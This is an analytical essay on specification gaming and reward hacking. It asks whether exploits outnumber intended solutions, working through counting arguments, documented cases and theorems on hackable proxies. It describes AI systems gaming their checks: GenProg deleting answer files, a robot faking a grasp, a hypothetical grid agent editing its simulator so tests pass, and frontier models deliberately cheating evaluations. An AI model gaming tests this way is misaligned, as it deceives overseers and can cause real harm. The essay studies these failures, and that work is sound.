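# Do unintended solutions outnumber intended ones among high-scoring behaviors?

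## What the claim says and how solutions can be counted

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, happens when a computer system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. It occurs wherever people use a search process to pick behavior by score. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Evolutionary algorithms copy and mutate the best-scoring candidates, and in automatic programming a test suite supplies the score. One common explanation is that most scores leave something out, so far more behaviors earn a high score by accident or trickery than by doing the intended task. On this account, a search guided only by the score will probably return an unintended behavior.

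Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a case in which researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward.

The *true objective* is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down, which here is red on blue. The *proxy objective* is the score that the system actually optimizes, here the height of one face. A *policy* is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation, and the *high-scoring set* contains every behavior that reaches a given score on the proxy. Stacking the blocks and flipping one of them both belong to that set. Flipping is an *exploit*, a behavior that scores high but fails the true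 objective, and specification gaming is a system's use of an exploit. Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Each condition that a designer forgets lets more behaviors into the high-scoring set, and some of them are easier to carry out than the task itself.

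Krakovna and colleagues also mention the "sheer number of ways" in which an agent can game an objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a stronger claim in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They argue that designers can patch any particular failure once they have identified it, but that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Their main theorem makes the strong assumption that the true value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other, which settles in advance much of how the outcomes are weighed.

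The explanation from numbers combines two claims. The majority claim is that exploits make up most of the high-scoring set. The search claim is that searches find exploits because exploits make up most of that set. Either can fail without the other. Exploits might be in the majority while something steers the search toward the few good solutions. Or the set might contain a single exploit that a search finds every time because it happens to score highest. A *counting argument* goes from "there are more Xs than Ys" to "we will probably get an X". Some researchers use the same form of argument to predict scheming, in which an AI performs well in training as a means of gaining power later.

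Both claims concern only high-scoring behaviors. Nearly everything a robot arm could do with two blocks achieves nothing and scores nothing. Marklund and colleagues make a related point about their model, in which random behavior is safe and the danger comes from competence.

### Surprises that are not exploits

An *intended solution* achieves the true objective in roughly the way the designer had in mind. Every other high-scoring behavior is an *unintended solution*, and some of these achieve the true objective by an unexpected route. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, won a game in which it played a type of move on the fifth line of the board that players learn to make only on the third or fourth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising machine behavior, classes the move as a success. The score rewarded winning, which was what the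 designers wanted.

The same collection includes a stranger case from quantum optics. The physicist Mario Krenn wrote an algorithm to design experiments and gave it equipment that, by his reckoning, could produce entanglement of at most nine dimensions. It returned a design with ten. Krenn discussed the result with his adviser for several days before he understood that the algorithm had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that he had not known. The design was sound, even though a result that exceeds a supposedly absolute limit looks just like a bug in the simulator.

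Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) made a similar separation earlier for evolutionary algorithms in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They put misspecified scores in one category, exploited software or hardware bugs in a second, solutions that simply exceeded the experimenters' expectations in a third, and solutions that resemble those found in nature in a fourth. Dharna and colleagues write that optimization does not distinguish between solutions that come from insight and those that exploit a loophole.

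People cannot always draw the line either. Krakovna and colleagues place AlphaGo's move and the flipped block on one spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to divide it. The judgment also depends on the purpose, since an agent that finds a loophole in an Atari game has shown that its algorithm works if the game is used only to compare learning algorithms, while the flipped block is a failure to someone who wants the blocks stacked. So a high-scoring set could consist mostly of unintended solutions and still contain hardly any exploits. For the majority claim to be a worry about safety, exploits would have to make up the larger part of the set.

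### A sorting test with 220 passing answers

Suppose a designer wants a program that sorts lists of three digits, and tests only that the output is in non-decreasing order. There are 1,000 lists of three digits, and 220 of them are in order (the number of ways to choose three digits from ten when repeats are allowed and order is ignored, or 12 × 11 × 10 / 6). For the input [3, 1, 2], the right output is [1, 2, 3], but [0, 0, 0] and [4, 7, 9] also pass. One passing output is right and the other 219 are exploits.

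With five different test inputs, one can treat each candidate as a table that lists its output for each input. The number of passing tables is 220⁵, or about 5 × 10¹¹, and only one of them is correct. Adding inputs means that exploits outnumber the correct solution by far more, but it also makes the test much harder to pass by luck. A random output passes on one input 22 percent of the time, while a random table passes on all five about once in 2,000 tries. The size of the exploits' majority is therefore a poor guide to how easily a wrong answer passes.

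If a second check requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, exactly one table passes both. Computer scientists define correct sorting by the same two conditions. Princeton University's *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of course material on proving programs correct, requires a sorting algorithm's output to be in order and to be a permutation of its input. The chapter also cautions that one can prove that a program meets its specification but not that the specification is the right one, a limit that applies to every proxy.

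Programmers often try worse specifications before they reach the full one. *Choosing properties in practice, part 1*, a programming tutorial from F# for Fun and Profit, illustrates this with an imaginary malicious developer who tries to pass each test without sorting anything. When the test checks only order, he returns an empty list, as an evolved program has actually done. When the test also compares lengths, he repeats the first element, so that 1, 2, 3 becomes 1, 1, 1. He fails only when the test checks that the output is a rearrangement of the input. The tutorial's first version of that check was too slow because it listed every permutation of the input, and a ten-item list has 3,628,800 of them. A more efficient version solved the problem, but designers sometimes settle for a weak proxy because the strong one takes too much time or computation.

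Even the strict test checks only five of the 1,000 inputs, so a table may contain anything for the other 995. Counted over all 1,000 inputs, 10²⁹⁸⁵ tables pass the strict test, and only one of them sorts every list. Whether "exactly one" or "one in 10²⁹⁸⁵" is the right figure depends on whether the designer cares about the untested lists, and designers nearly always do.

### Counting programs instead of behaviors

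Comparing the number of intended and unintended solutions requires a *measure*, which assigns a weight to each solution. The figures above give every table the same weight. But a search usually works on programs or on the parameters of a neural network, and many programs can produce the same table. Counting programs therefore gives more weight to the tables that more programs produce.

Langdon (2002), in *How many Good Programs are there?*, modeled the functions that random programs without recursion compute and found that most are constants, which give the same output for every input. Langdon later proved similar results for linear programs by treating each one as a table from inputs to outputs. Constants are common because ordinary instructions overwrite data, so a long random program tends to erase every trace of its input before it finishes. A constant program cannot sort, but if every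 three-digit constant were equally common, 22 percent of constant programs would pass the order check, and they would far outnumber the rare programs that sort. The rearrangement check eliminates every constant program as soon as two test inputs contain different digits.

A change of programming language can shift the count as much as a change of test. Stimpson (2011), in *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming*, generated large numbers of random programs in three small languages and measured what fraction sorted a list correctly. With two variables available, the results were:

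| Building blocks | Program length | Share of random programs that sort |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made loop; compare two items and swap if out of order | 5 statements | about 1 in 760 |
| Loops built from jumps and counters; same compare-and-swap | 25 statements | about 1 in 390,000 |
| Loops built from jumps and counters; separate compare and swap | 30 statements | about 1 in 31 million |

The task is the same in every row, but the density of correct programs varies by a factor of about 40,000. Program length also varies, so the building blocks do not account for all of the difference. In these languages, a program can alter the list only by swapping items, so its output is always a rearrangement of its input. Stimpson's programs therefore could not have exploited the order check by returning an empty list or three zeros, and checking the order is enough to show whether a program sorted the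 lists tried.

Solutions can also be weighted by length, so that shorter programs count for more. A program that always outputs 0, 0, 0 is very short, but so is a correct one if the language comes with a sorting library. In the tutorial's code, the correct solution is the single expression `List.sort`. *Software Libraries and Their Reuse* proves more generally that any problem domain has infinitely many components that reduce expected program size. Without the library, the Princeton chapter needs two recursive functions to sort, and returning a constant looks much simpler. When lists vary in length and the test compares lengths, an unintended solution can be longer than the correct one. The malicious developer's trick of repeating the first element takes several lines of code, which is more than the correct library call.

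### Counting by what a search proposes

The remaining way to count weights each behavior by the probability that a particular search proposes it before scoring. These probabilities form the search's *base distribution*. A search that tries digits at random proposes every output equally often, so the odds stay at 219 to 1 against the right answer. A language model trained on public code would presumably write the library call most of the time, so the correct table would have most of the probability even though it is one of half a trillion.

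Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example small enough to compute exactly. A system can produce five outputs, and the designer might score them with either of two flawed proxies:

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
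| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Suppose an output passes if its proxy score is at least 0.8, and the intended solution is c, the only output with a high true reward. Under proxy A, c, d and e pass, so exploits outnumber the intended solution two to one, but c has 80 percent of the passing outputs' base probability. Under proxy B, a and c pass, which is an even split by number, but a has 76 percent of the probability. Compared with weighting by probability, counting outputs therefore overstates the share of unintended solutions under A and understates it under B. The result also depends on the cutoff, since c does not pass under either proxy if the cutoff is raised to 0.9.

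None of these measures is the natural one in general. Weighing all behaviors equally applies the *principle of indifference*, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no known reason to favor one. Bertrand's paradox shows that the principle's answer can change with how one describes the possibilities. A prediction of what a given search will return should start from the base distribution.

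### The odds for a search that samples and filters

The simplest search draws candidates from its base distribution and keeps whichever ones pass. Write I for candidates that do the task as intended and U for all the rest, and let q(I) and q(U) be their shares of the proposals. Then, among the candidates that pass,

odds of intended to unintended = [q(I) × P(pass | I)] / [q(U) × P(pass | U)]

where P(pass | I) is the chance that an intended candidate passes and P(pass | U) is the same chance for any other. The top line is the share of all proposals that are intended and pass, and the bottom line is the share that are unintended and pass. Someone who cares only about exploits can move the surprising but valid candidates to the top line.

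Suppose that correct candidates always pass and that every unintended candidate is simply wrong. The share of passing candidates that are correct then depends on two numbers:

| Correct share of proposals | Wrong ones pass 22% of the time | Wrong ones pass 1% | Wrong ones pass 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 4% | 50% | 91% |
| 50% | 82% | 99% | 99.9% |

In the middle column, the correct share of passing candidates ranges from 1 percent to 99 percent because the proposals differ, even though the test is equally good throughout. When only one proposal in ten thousand is correct, a large majority of passing candidates are exploits, even if the test passes only 1 percent of wrong candidates.

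The number of distinct exploits is not in the formula and can affect the result only through q(U) and P(pass | U). In the sorting test with five inputs and only the order check, a search that proposes tables uniformly at random has a one in 10¹⁵ chance of proposing the correct one, and the odds in favor of the correct table are 1 to 5 × 10¹¹, the same as the bare count. If the proposals come instead from a programmer who sorts correctly half the time and otherwise returns random digits, the odds become about 1,900 to 1 in favor of the correct table, although the high-scoring set has not changed. If the programmer's mistakes are constant lists in ascending order, which always pass, the odds fall to even, so the kind of mistake a search makes can matter as much as how often it makes one.

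### Searches that do more than filter

Many searches look for the highest score they can find, and the search claim needs a separate test for these. In best-of-n selection, a system draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Under Wahi's proxy A, this favors output e, which has a perfect proxy score and a true reward of 0.10. A single draw returns e 0.5 percent of the time, 100 draws return it 39 percent of the time, and 1,000 draws return it over 99 percent of the time. As n grows, average true reward rises to about 0.68, then falls toward 0.10. One rare exploit is enough to cause this fall, and how common it is matters little when n is large. If e were half as common, 1,000 draws would still return it 92 percent of the time.

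Wahi also ran two other methods on the same outputs and proxy. One could shift probability freely among the outputs, and its true reward peaked at about 0.67 before falling to 0.40 under the strongest pressure tried. The other, a stand-in for changing a prompt, could shift probability only in one fixed direction and by a limited amount. Its true reward ended at 0.60 because it could not put all its probability on e. Krakovna and colleagues similarly expect that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would never reach.

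Evolutionary search builds each round of proposals from the last round's winners, and the density of working programs only partly predicts how long it takes to find one. Stimpson measured how many generations his populations needed to produce a working sort. When he added variables, which made working programs rarer, the number of generations grew roughly as one over the square root of their density, so programs a hundred times rarer took about ten times as many generations to find. Density was a poor predictor when he changed other things. In the language with ready-made loops and two variables, lengthening the programs from 6 statements to 20 more than doubled the density of working ones, but the median search slowed from 240 generations to 368. Of the two languages that build loops from jumps, the one with separate compare and swap instructions had working programs 80 times as rare but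 needed only 16 percent more generations. Stimpson's tentative explanation is that in the other language a mutation could break a nearly finished loop and still raise the score, by putting a compare-and-swap in its place. These experiments counted correct programs and not exploits, but they help show whether counting solutions predicts what a search will find.

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* contrasts older systems, which usually stumbled on exploits through random exploration, with recent language models, which often reason about the evaluation and then deliberately act to score well on it. A candidate built to pass will usually pass, so P(pass | U) is no longer close to the chance that a random wrong answer passes. If 1 percent of a model's proposals are correct, 2 percent are exploits aimed at the test, and both kinds always pass, then at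 least two-thirds of what passes is exploits. This is true whether half a trillion wrong tables would pass the test or only the one that the model worked out.

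## What documented cases of specification gaming show about proportions

The usual evidence for the majority claim is a few well-known cases from games, robotics and artificial evolution. Each case shows that a proxy had at least one exploit and that a particular search reached it. It is harder to establish what other behaviors scored highly, and these differ a good deal from case to case.

### Five cases and their high-scoring sets

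CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained with those points as its reward. The agent steered into an isolated lagoon and circled there, timing its turns to hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored about 20 percent more than human players.

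The loop also scored more than a boat can earn by completing the course normally, so which behaviors count as high-scoring depends on the cutoff. If the cutoff is a typical human score, the high-scoring set contains both ordinary races and loops, in proportions that OpenAI did not measure. Above the score of the best ordinary race, the set contains only unintended solutions, so they are the majority even if the lagoon loop is the only exploit in the game.

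Krakovna and colleagues trace the loop to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps toward a goal as well as for reaching it. Potential-based shaping, in which the reward for each step equals the change in some measure of progress, leaves the best policy unchanged. Under this kind of shaping, an agent that goes in a circle loses any shaping reward it gained along the way.

A reward for partial progress also opened the loophole in an experiment on evolved circuits. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, from ten transistors. A computer wired the transistors together in different ways through a board of programmable switches and scored each circuit's output:

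fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the amplitude of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over two milliseconds, and k is a constant. The target was 25 kHz, and a circuit at 60 Hz or below scored only its amplitude, a. Transistors almost never start to oscillate by chance, and preliminary searches that rewarded only oscillation had failed. The experimenters therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the search started.

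Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored well with weak, fluctuating signals of 10 to 50 millivolts. They had apparently used the tracks of the printed circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. Those waves were stable enough to score well in a two-millisecond test. The experimenters had set the 60 Hz floor to exclude mains hum, which is 50 Hz in Britain, but had not foreseen the radio interference.

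This famous exploit therefore comes from an experiment in which at most half of the runs produced exploits. Bird and Layzell do not say how many of the other ten runs produced radios. Even if all ten did, the long-run share could be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval), because the sample is only 20 runs. A stricter cutoff would also have helped here, unlike in CoastRunners, because a true oscillator with a stronger and steadier signal at the target frequency scores higher than a radio.

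The count of ten successes depends on a lenient reading of the true objective. Some of the oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones could shift the frequency by up to 30 percent. A manufacturer who wanted to copy the design would probably call such circuits failures, and exploits might then be in the majority.

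The program that returned an empty list came from GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code and scoring each version by the number of tests it passes. Lehman and colleagues recount that researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave GenProg a sorting program that sometimes failed, along with tests that checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests. A correct repair would have passed them too, so the intended solution and the exploit tied for the top score. Which one the search returned may have depended on how many possible programs implemented each solution, or on how many edits each needed. The anecdote includes neither number, though researchers have since counted correct and incorrect patches for systems of this kind.

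In another GenProg experiment, the score compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files, and one program deleted the files. The test then gave that program and all its peers perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. A count of high-scoring programs would therefore have been very different before and after the deletion.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which a person watches two short clips of an agent and picks the one closer to the goal. A learned model turns these choices into a reward. One simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Anything that looked like a grasp from that camera scored high. A single view gives little information about depth, so a hand can look right at many distances from the camera but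 can actually grasp the object at only one of them. If every distance counts equally, unintended solutions outnumber intended ones in this case. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge, which presumably ruled out most of the false positions at once.

Lehman and colleagues also include a case in which one can nearly count the exploits. In a 1997 class competition at the University of Texas at Austin, programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One evolved player won many games by immediately moving to a square extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. Only a limited number of squares are close enough to the rest of the game to be useful in honest play, but infinitely many are far enough away to crash an opponent. Exploits therefore vastly outnumber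 sensible moves, though the proportion could be quite different among the neural networks that choose the moves.

### Catalogs without a denominator

Krakovna and colleagues described the best-known list of such cases in 2020, when it held about 60 examples. The list includes only specification gaming, so exploits make up 100 percent of it. The collection by Lehman and colleagues is broader because it also includes surprising but valid solutions. They asked for anecdotes on digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. People had no reason to submit runs that went as planned, and the number of such runs is unknown.

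Lehman and colleagues write that digital evolution probably surprises people most often when researchers select for something other than what they intended. This ranks one kind of surprise against others and leaves out unsurprising runs. Some exploits also go unreported, because researchers often treat them as obstacles, fix the bugs and leave the episodes out of their published papers. The catalogs therefore miss an unknown number of exploits as well as nearly all ordinary successes.

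Another limitation is that an anecdote normally records only where a run ended. The run never visited most of the other high-scoring behaviors, so its endpoint is a single draw from however many there were. Repeated runs would be more informative. Suppose that runs land on solutions in proportion to their abundance, as the search claim implies, and that a share s of the high-scoring set consists of exploits. The chance that 20 independent runs all avoid exploits is (1 − s)²⁰, which drops below 5 percent once s is above 13.9 percent. Twenty clean runs would therefore put the exploit share below about 14 percent at 95 percent confidence. The same reasoning gives these bounds:

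| Runs | Exploits found | Share of exploits, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | above 5% |
| 5 | 5 | above 55% |
| 20 | 0 | below 14% |
| 59 | 0 | below 5% |
| 299 | 0 | below 1% |
| Unknown, published because of the exploit | 1 | anything above zero |

Nearly all the classic cases belong in the last row. If only 1 percent of a high-scoring set were exploits, 300 runs across different laboratories would still have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one, and people would hear about that run. The row for five runs shows that little extra work would have been needed to establish a majority. Five exploits in five runs would be enough, provided the study would have reported any outcome. All of this assumes that runs sample the set evenly. If an exploit is easier to reach than its share of the set suggests, repeated runs measure what the search tends to find and are much weaker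 evidence of what the set contains.

### Robots with more than one way to move

One anecdote in the collection by Lehman and colleagues does compare how much of the search space two solutions occupy. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici built small robots with two light sensors and two wheels, and evolved the strengths of the connections between them. They wanted to see whether evolution would find a well-known design in which each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, steering the robot toward the light. Some robots instead reached the light by spinning in lopsided loops, and others backed into it. Their analysis showed that spinning occupies an extremely large part of the space of possible connection strengths, while the classic design occupies a tiny part because it needs a delicate balance.

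In this case, unintended solutions took up more of the space the search explored, and the search often found them, as expected if searches find such solutions because they are more numerous. But the spinning robots did reach the light, so spinning was not an exploit. They also worked at higher motor speeds than the classic design could handle and coped better with differences between individual robots. Their better performance could therefore explain the result just as well as their greater number.

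The closest thing to a survey of high-scoring behaviors in the classic literature comes from work on damaged robots. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) prepared a large repertoire of gaits in simulation so that a six-legged robot could find a new way to walk within minutes of breaking a leg. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides gaits into types and keeps the fastest gait it finds of each type. They defined a gait's type by the fraction of time that each of the six feet spent on the ground, rounded to one of five values, which makes 5⁶ = 15,625 possible types. After 40 million iterations, the collection held about 13,000 gaits, or 83 percent of the possible types.

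One possible type of gait keeps all six feet off the ground all the time. Lehman and colleagues report that the team thought this was impossible, but the algorithm returned a robot that flips onto its back and walks on its elbows. They class this as a valid solution because the robot does move quickly without using its feet.

The 13,000 gaits show how many different ways a six-legged robot can move forward, but not how common each way is. A controller has 36 settings with 21 possible values each, so there are about 4 × 10⁴⁷ possible controllers, and the algorithm keeps only one of each type, however many exist. The no-feet gait fills one place in the collection whether one controller in three produces it or one in a trillion. Many of the other gaits might also fail a fixed speed cutoff, because a slow gait keeps its place until the algorithm finds a faster one of the same type. Cully and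 colleagues did not sort the gaits into intended and unintended ones, and unusual gaits were part of what they wanted.

The team did close one loophole on the physical robot. Damage sometimes made the robot flip over, and the camera-based tracking system could then record several meters of travel. The team set any reading below zero or above two meters to zero so that an overturned robot could not earn a high score from a measurement error.

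A second search method also produced upside-down walking. *Competitiveness of MAP-Elites against Proximal Policy Optimization on locomotion tasks* (2020) compares MAP-Elites with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on a simulated six-legged robot. Under PPO, the robot "quite often" flipped onto its back and walked that way. This suggests such gaits are not rare, though the phrase is not a count. The paper describes the gait as a local optimum, a solution that small changes do not improve, and connects it to the robot model's lower legs, which stick out above the knee joints. The median distance was 1.5 meters for PPO and 3 meters for MAP-Elites, so a higher cutoff for high-scoring behavior might well exclude many of the upside-down walkers.

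### Counting proxies instead of behaviors

Choosing a set of proxies in advance and recording what happens with each one avoids some of the selection bias in anecdotes. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments: highway traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies underweighted one part of the true objective, others replaced it with a related quantity, and one measured traffic speed only near a merge. They trained agents on each proxy, mainly varying the size of the neural network, and compared proxy reward with true reward. True reward fell as agents became more capable in five of the nine settings, and the fall was sudden in four of those.

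In one traffic setting, the true objective included short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which let the many cars already on the highway move faster but kept the stopped car's passengers from moving at all. The road and the proxy were the same for both, so the number of high-scoring behaviors at a fixed cutoff would also be the same and could not explain why the outcome changed.

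Five out of nine is 56 percent. With so few settings, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 21 to 86 percent even if the nine were a random sample of the proxies people use. The sample was not random, because Pan and colleagues built the settings to study gaming. The figure also leaves out some exploits. In one Riverraid setting, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. More capable agents generally earned more true reward there, so the setting is not among the five. But some agents used a simulator bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it survived without firing. At least six of the nine settings therefore had an exploit that agents found during training.

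Pan and colleagues also assembled trained agents as a test for software that detects gaming. One of the researchers labeled each agent acceptable or problematic according to its true reward:

| Setting | Agents | Problematic |
|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, misweighted proxy | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 16 | 9 (56%) |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of commute time | 23 | 7 (30%) |
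| Highway bottleneck, misweighted proxy | 12 | 9 (75%) |
| COVID response, political cost ignored | 13 | 6 (46%) |

The total is 38 problematic agents out of 74, or 51 percent. This is not a reliable estimate of the missing share, because the labels were relative to the other agents in the same setting and the researchers left out agents that were hard to classify. At least 70 percent of the agents for one of the two misweighted traffic proxies in the table are labeled problematic, though this seems to be a proxy that the same paper lists as causing no misalignment. The agents also differed in size by design and did not all reach the same proxy score, whereas the majority claim is about behaviors with the same score.

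Pan and colleagues ran trained agents 30 times each and found that proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most settings, including some where gaming occurred. This correlation helps explain why a proxy can look sound in ordinary runs, before anyone optimizes it hard.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested randomly generated proxies in small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random networks of up to 512 states. In each environment, the researchers drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending in increasing amounts of the other. They then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure. The experiments produced 30,400 data points in all, and true reward rose and later fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments.

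This study has a clear denominator, the combinations of environment, true reward and proxy. The percentage is an average over the combinations the researchers chose to try, and random reward functions may not resemble the mistakes designers make. It also leaves out proxies that lead to a poor result without an initial improvement, and it counts a slight fall the same as a collapse. Neither 19.3 percent nor 56 percent is a share of the behaviors in any one high-scoring set. But both figures show that many flawed proxies survived the optimization these researchers applied, which weakens the inference from the classic cases that gaming is nearly inevitable.

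### Fixing one exploit and meeting the next

In some of the stories that Lehman and colleagues collected, experimenters closed one loophole and then met another. Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Some became tall, motionless towers. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. The search produced a long pole with a heavy head, which kicked off, toppled over and swung its foot into the air, improving the score nearly tenfold.

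William Punch worked with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and his algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed their energy model to forbid this. The next result violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of digital organisms from evolving faster replication. He tested each mutant in isolation and eliminated those that replicated faster than their parents. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. After Ofria randomized the inputs, the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up replication, so some passed the test by luck. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

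Each of these sequences shows that at least two kinds of exploit existed, but not what share of high-scoring behaviors were exploits. The second exploit might not even have scored well under the original rule, because a fix such as Krcah's replaces the score instead of narrowing which behaviors score well. Most of the sequences in the collection also end with an intended solution. In every GenProg case, a better score or a ban on certain behaviors eventually led to properly repaired programs.

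How much harm an exploit does depends largely on what the system controls, so the harmlessness of the classic cases is no evidence about how many exploits there are. Most of those cases were harmless and easy to fix, which is a natural objection to using them as a warning. OpenAI called the boat's behavior "harmless and amusing" in the context of a video game. Krakovna and colleagues concede that exploits of simulator bugs can seem irrelevant to the real world, which has no simulator to exploit. They reply that these exploits come from false assumptions about how the world works, which designers also make outside simulators. A system that manages real traffic, for example, might depend on the unstated assumption that the routing infrastructure has no security holes.

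How easily exploits can be fixed is better evidence of how many there are, but weaker evidence than one might expect. Suppose half the solutions in a high-scoring set are intended and the other half consists of fifty kinds of exploit, each making up 1 percent of the total. Each run is equally likely to end in any of the solutions. When a run ends in an exploit, the researcher removes that kind and tries again, stopping at the first intended solution. There is a 94 percent chance that the researcher will need three patches or fewer. At least 47 kinds of exploit would then remain, and the next run would have nearly an even chance of ending in one of them.

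If a single kind of exploit made up the whole half, one patch would remove the problem. In both cases, the researcher would make a patch or two and then get a good result. Twenty more runs would distinguish the cases, because the chance of 20 clean runs with 47 kinds of exploit still in place is less than one in 100,000. The published anecdotes seldom include such a test.

When a few patches are enough to produce the intended behavior, that is some evidence that exploits are not a very large majority. If exploits made up 95 percent of the set, again in kinds of 1 percent each, three patches or fewer would be enough only 19 percent of the time. But real patches can remove many kinds at once, which weakens this evidence. For example, in another experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, simulated animals were supposed to learn which objects were edible. Food and poison always alternated,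 so networks evolved that ignored the objects and followed the pattern. Randomizing the order defeated every strategy that relied on it.

A repair that works against one search may also fail against a stronger one. The traffic proxy that Pan and colleagues tested appeared to need no repair when the networks were small. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that current AI agents often look for another way to cheat when developers block the first.

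## Theorems on whether a proxy can be gamed at all

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when a proxy without loopholes can exist. They call two reward functions *hackable* if some policy earns more than another under the first function but less under the second. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

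Two kinds of unhackable proxy are of little use. An *equivalent* proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, so a designer who has one has already solved the problem. A *trivial* proxy gives every policy the same value, so it cannot guide a search. Skalse and colleagues asked whether an unhackable proxy can be neither equivalent nor trivial.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight policies, and the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable over these eight policies, because any policy that scores higher on it cleans at least one more of those two rooms, which makes up for leaving the kitchen dirty. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic alone is hackable. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning only the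 other two rooms scores 0, but the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

### Why random policies make almost every proxy hackable

The safe proxy becomes hackable if the robot can use stochastic policies, which may choose actions with any probabilities. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, which earns 1 under both rewards. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90 percent of the time, which earns 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward. The two rewards therefore rank these policies in opposite order. Skalse and colleagues prove that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, a proxy that is unhackable over all stochastic policies must be either trivial or equivalent to the true reward.

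The result follows because expected reward is linear in a policy's *visit counts*, which list how often, on average, the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Expected reward is the sum of each visit count times the reward for that action in that state. Two reward functions are therefore like two hillsides over the same map, each with the same slope everywhere. Unless both slope in exactly the same direction, some small step from any interior point goes up one hillside and down the other, so the policies at the two ends of that step are a misranked pair.

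Policies with memory allow a shorter proof. Two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable must share a best policy and a worst one. An agent can mix these two policies by tossing a weighted coin at the start and following the chosen one throughout. Suppose some other policy's value lies 40 percent of the way from worst to best under the proxy but 60 percent of the way under the true reward. An even mixture of best and worst then scores higher than that policy under the proxy and lower under the true reward. To avoid such conflicts, every policy must lie equally far up both scales, which makes the two rankings identical.

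The theorem covers any set of policies that has volume, meaning that the set contains a policy from which every sufficiently small change in behavior stays inside the set. The set of policies that score within a fixed margin of the best has volume, and so does the set of nearly deterministic policies. The theorem therefore still applies when a designer considers only high-scoring policies, which are the ones the majority claim is about. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the same theorem as a special case of a result that also covers errors in an agent's model of its environment.

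### What changes when the set of policies is finite

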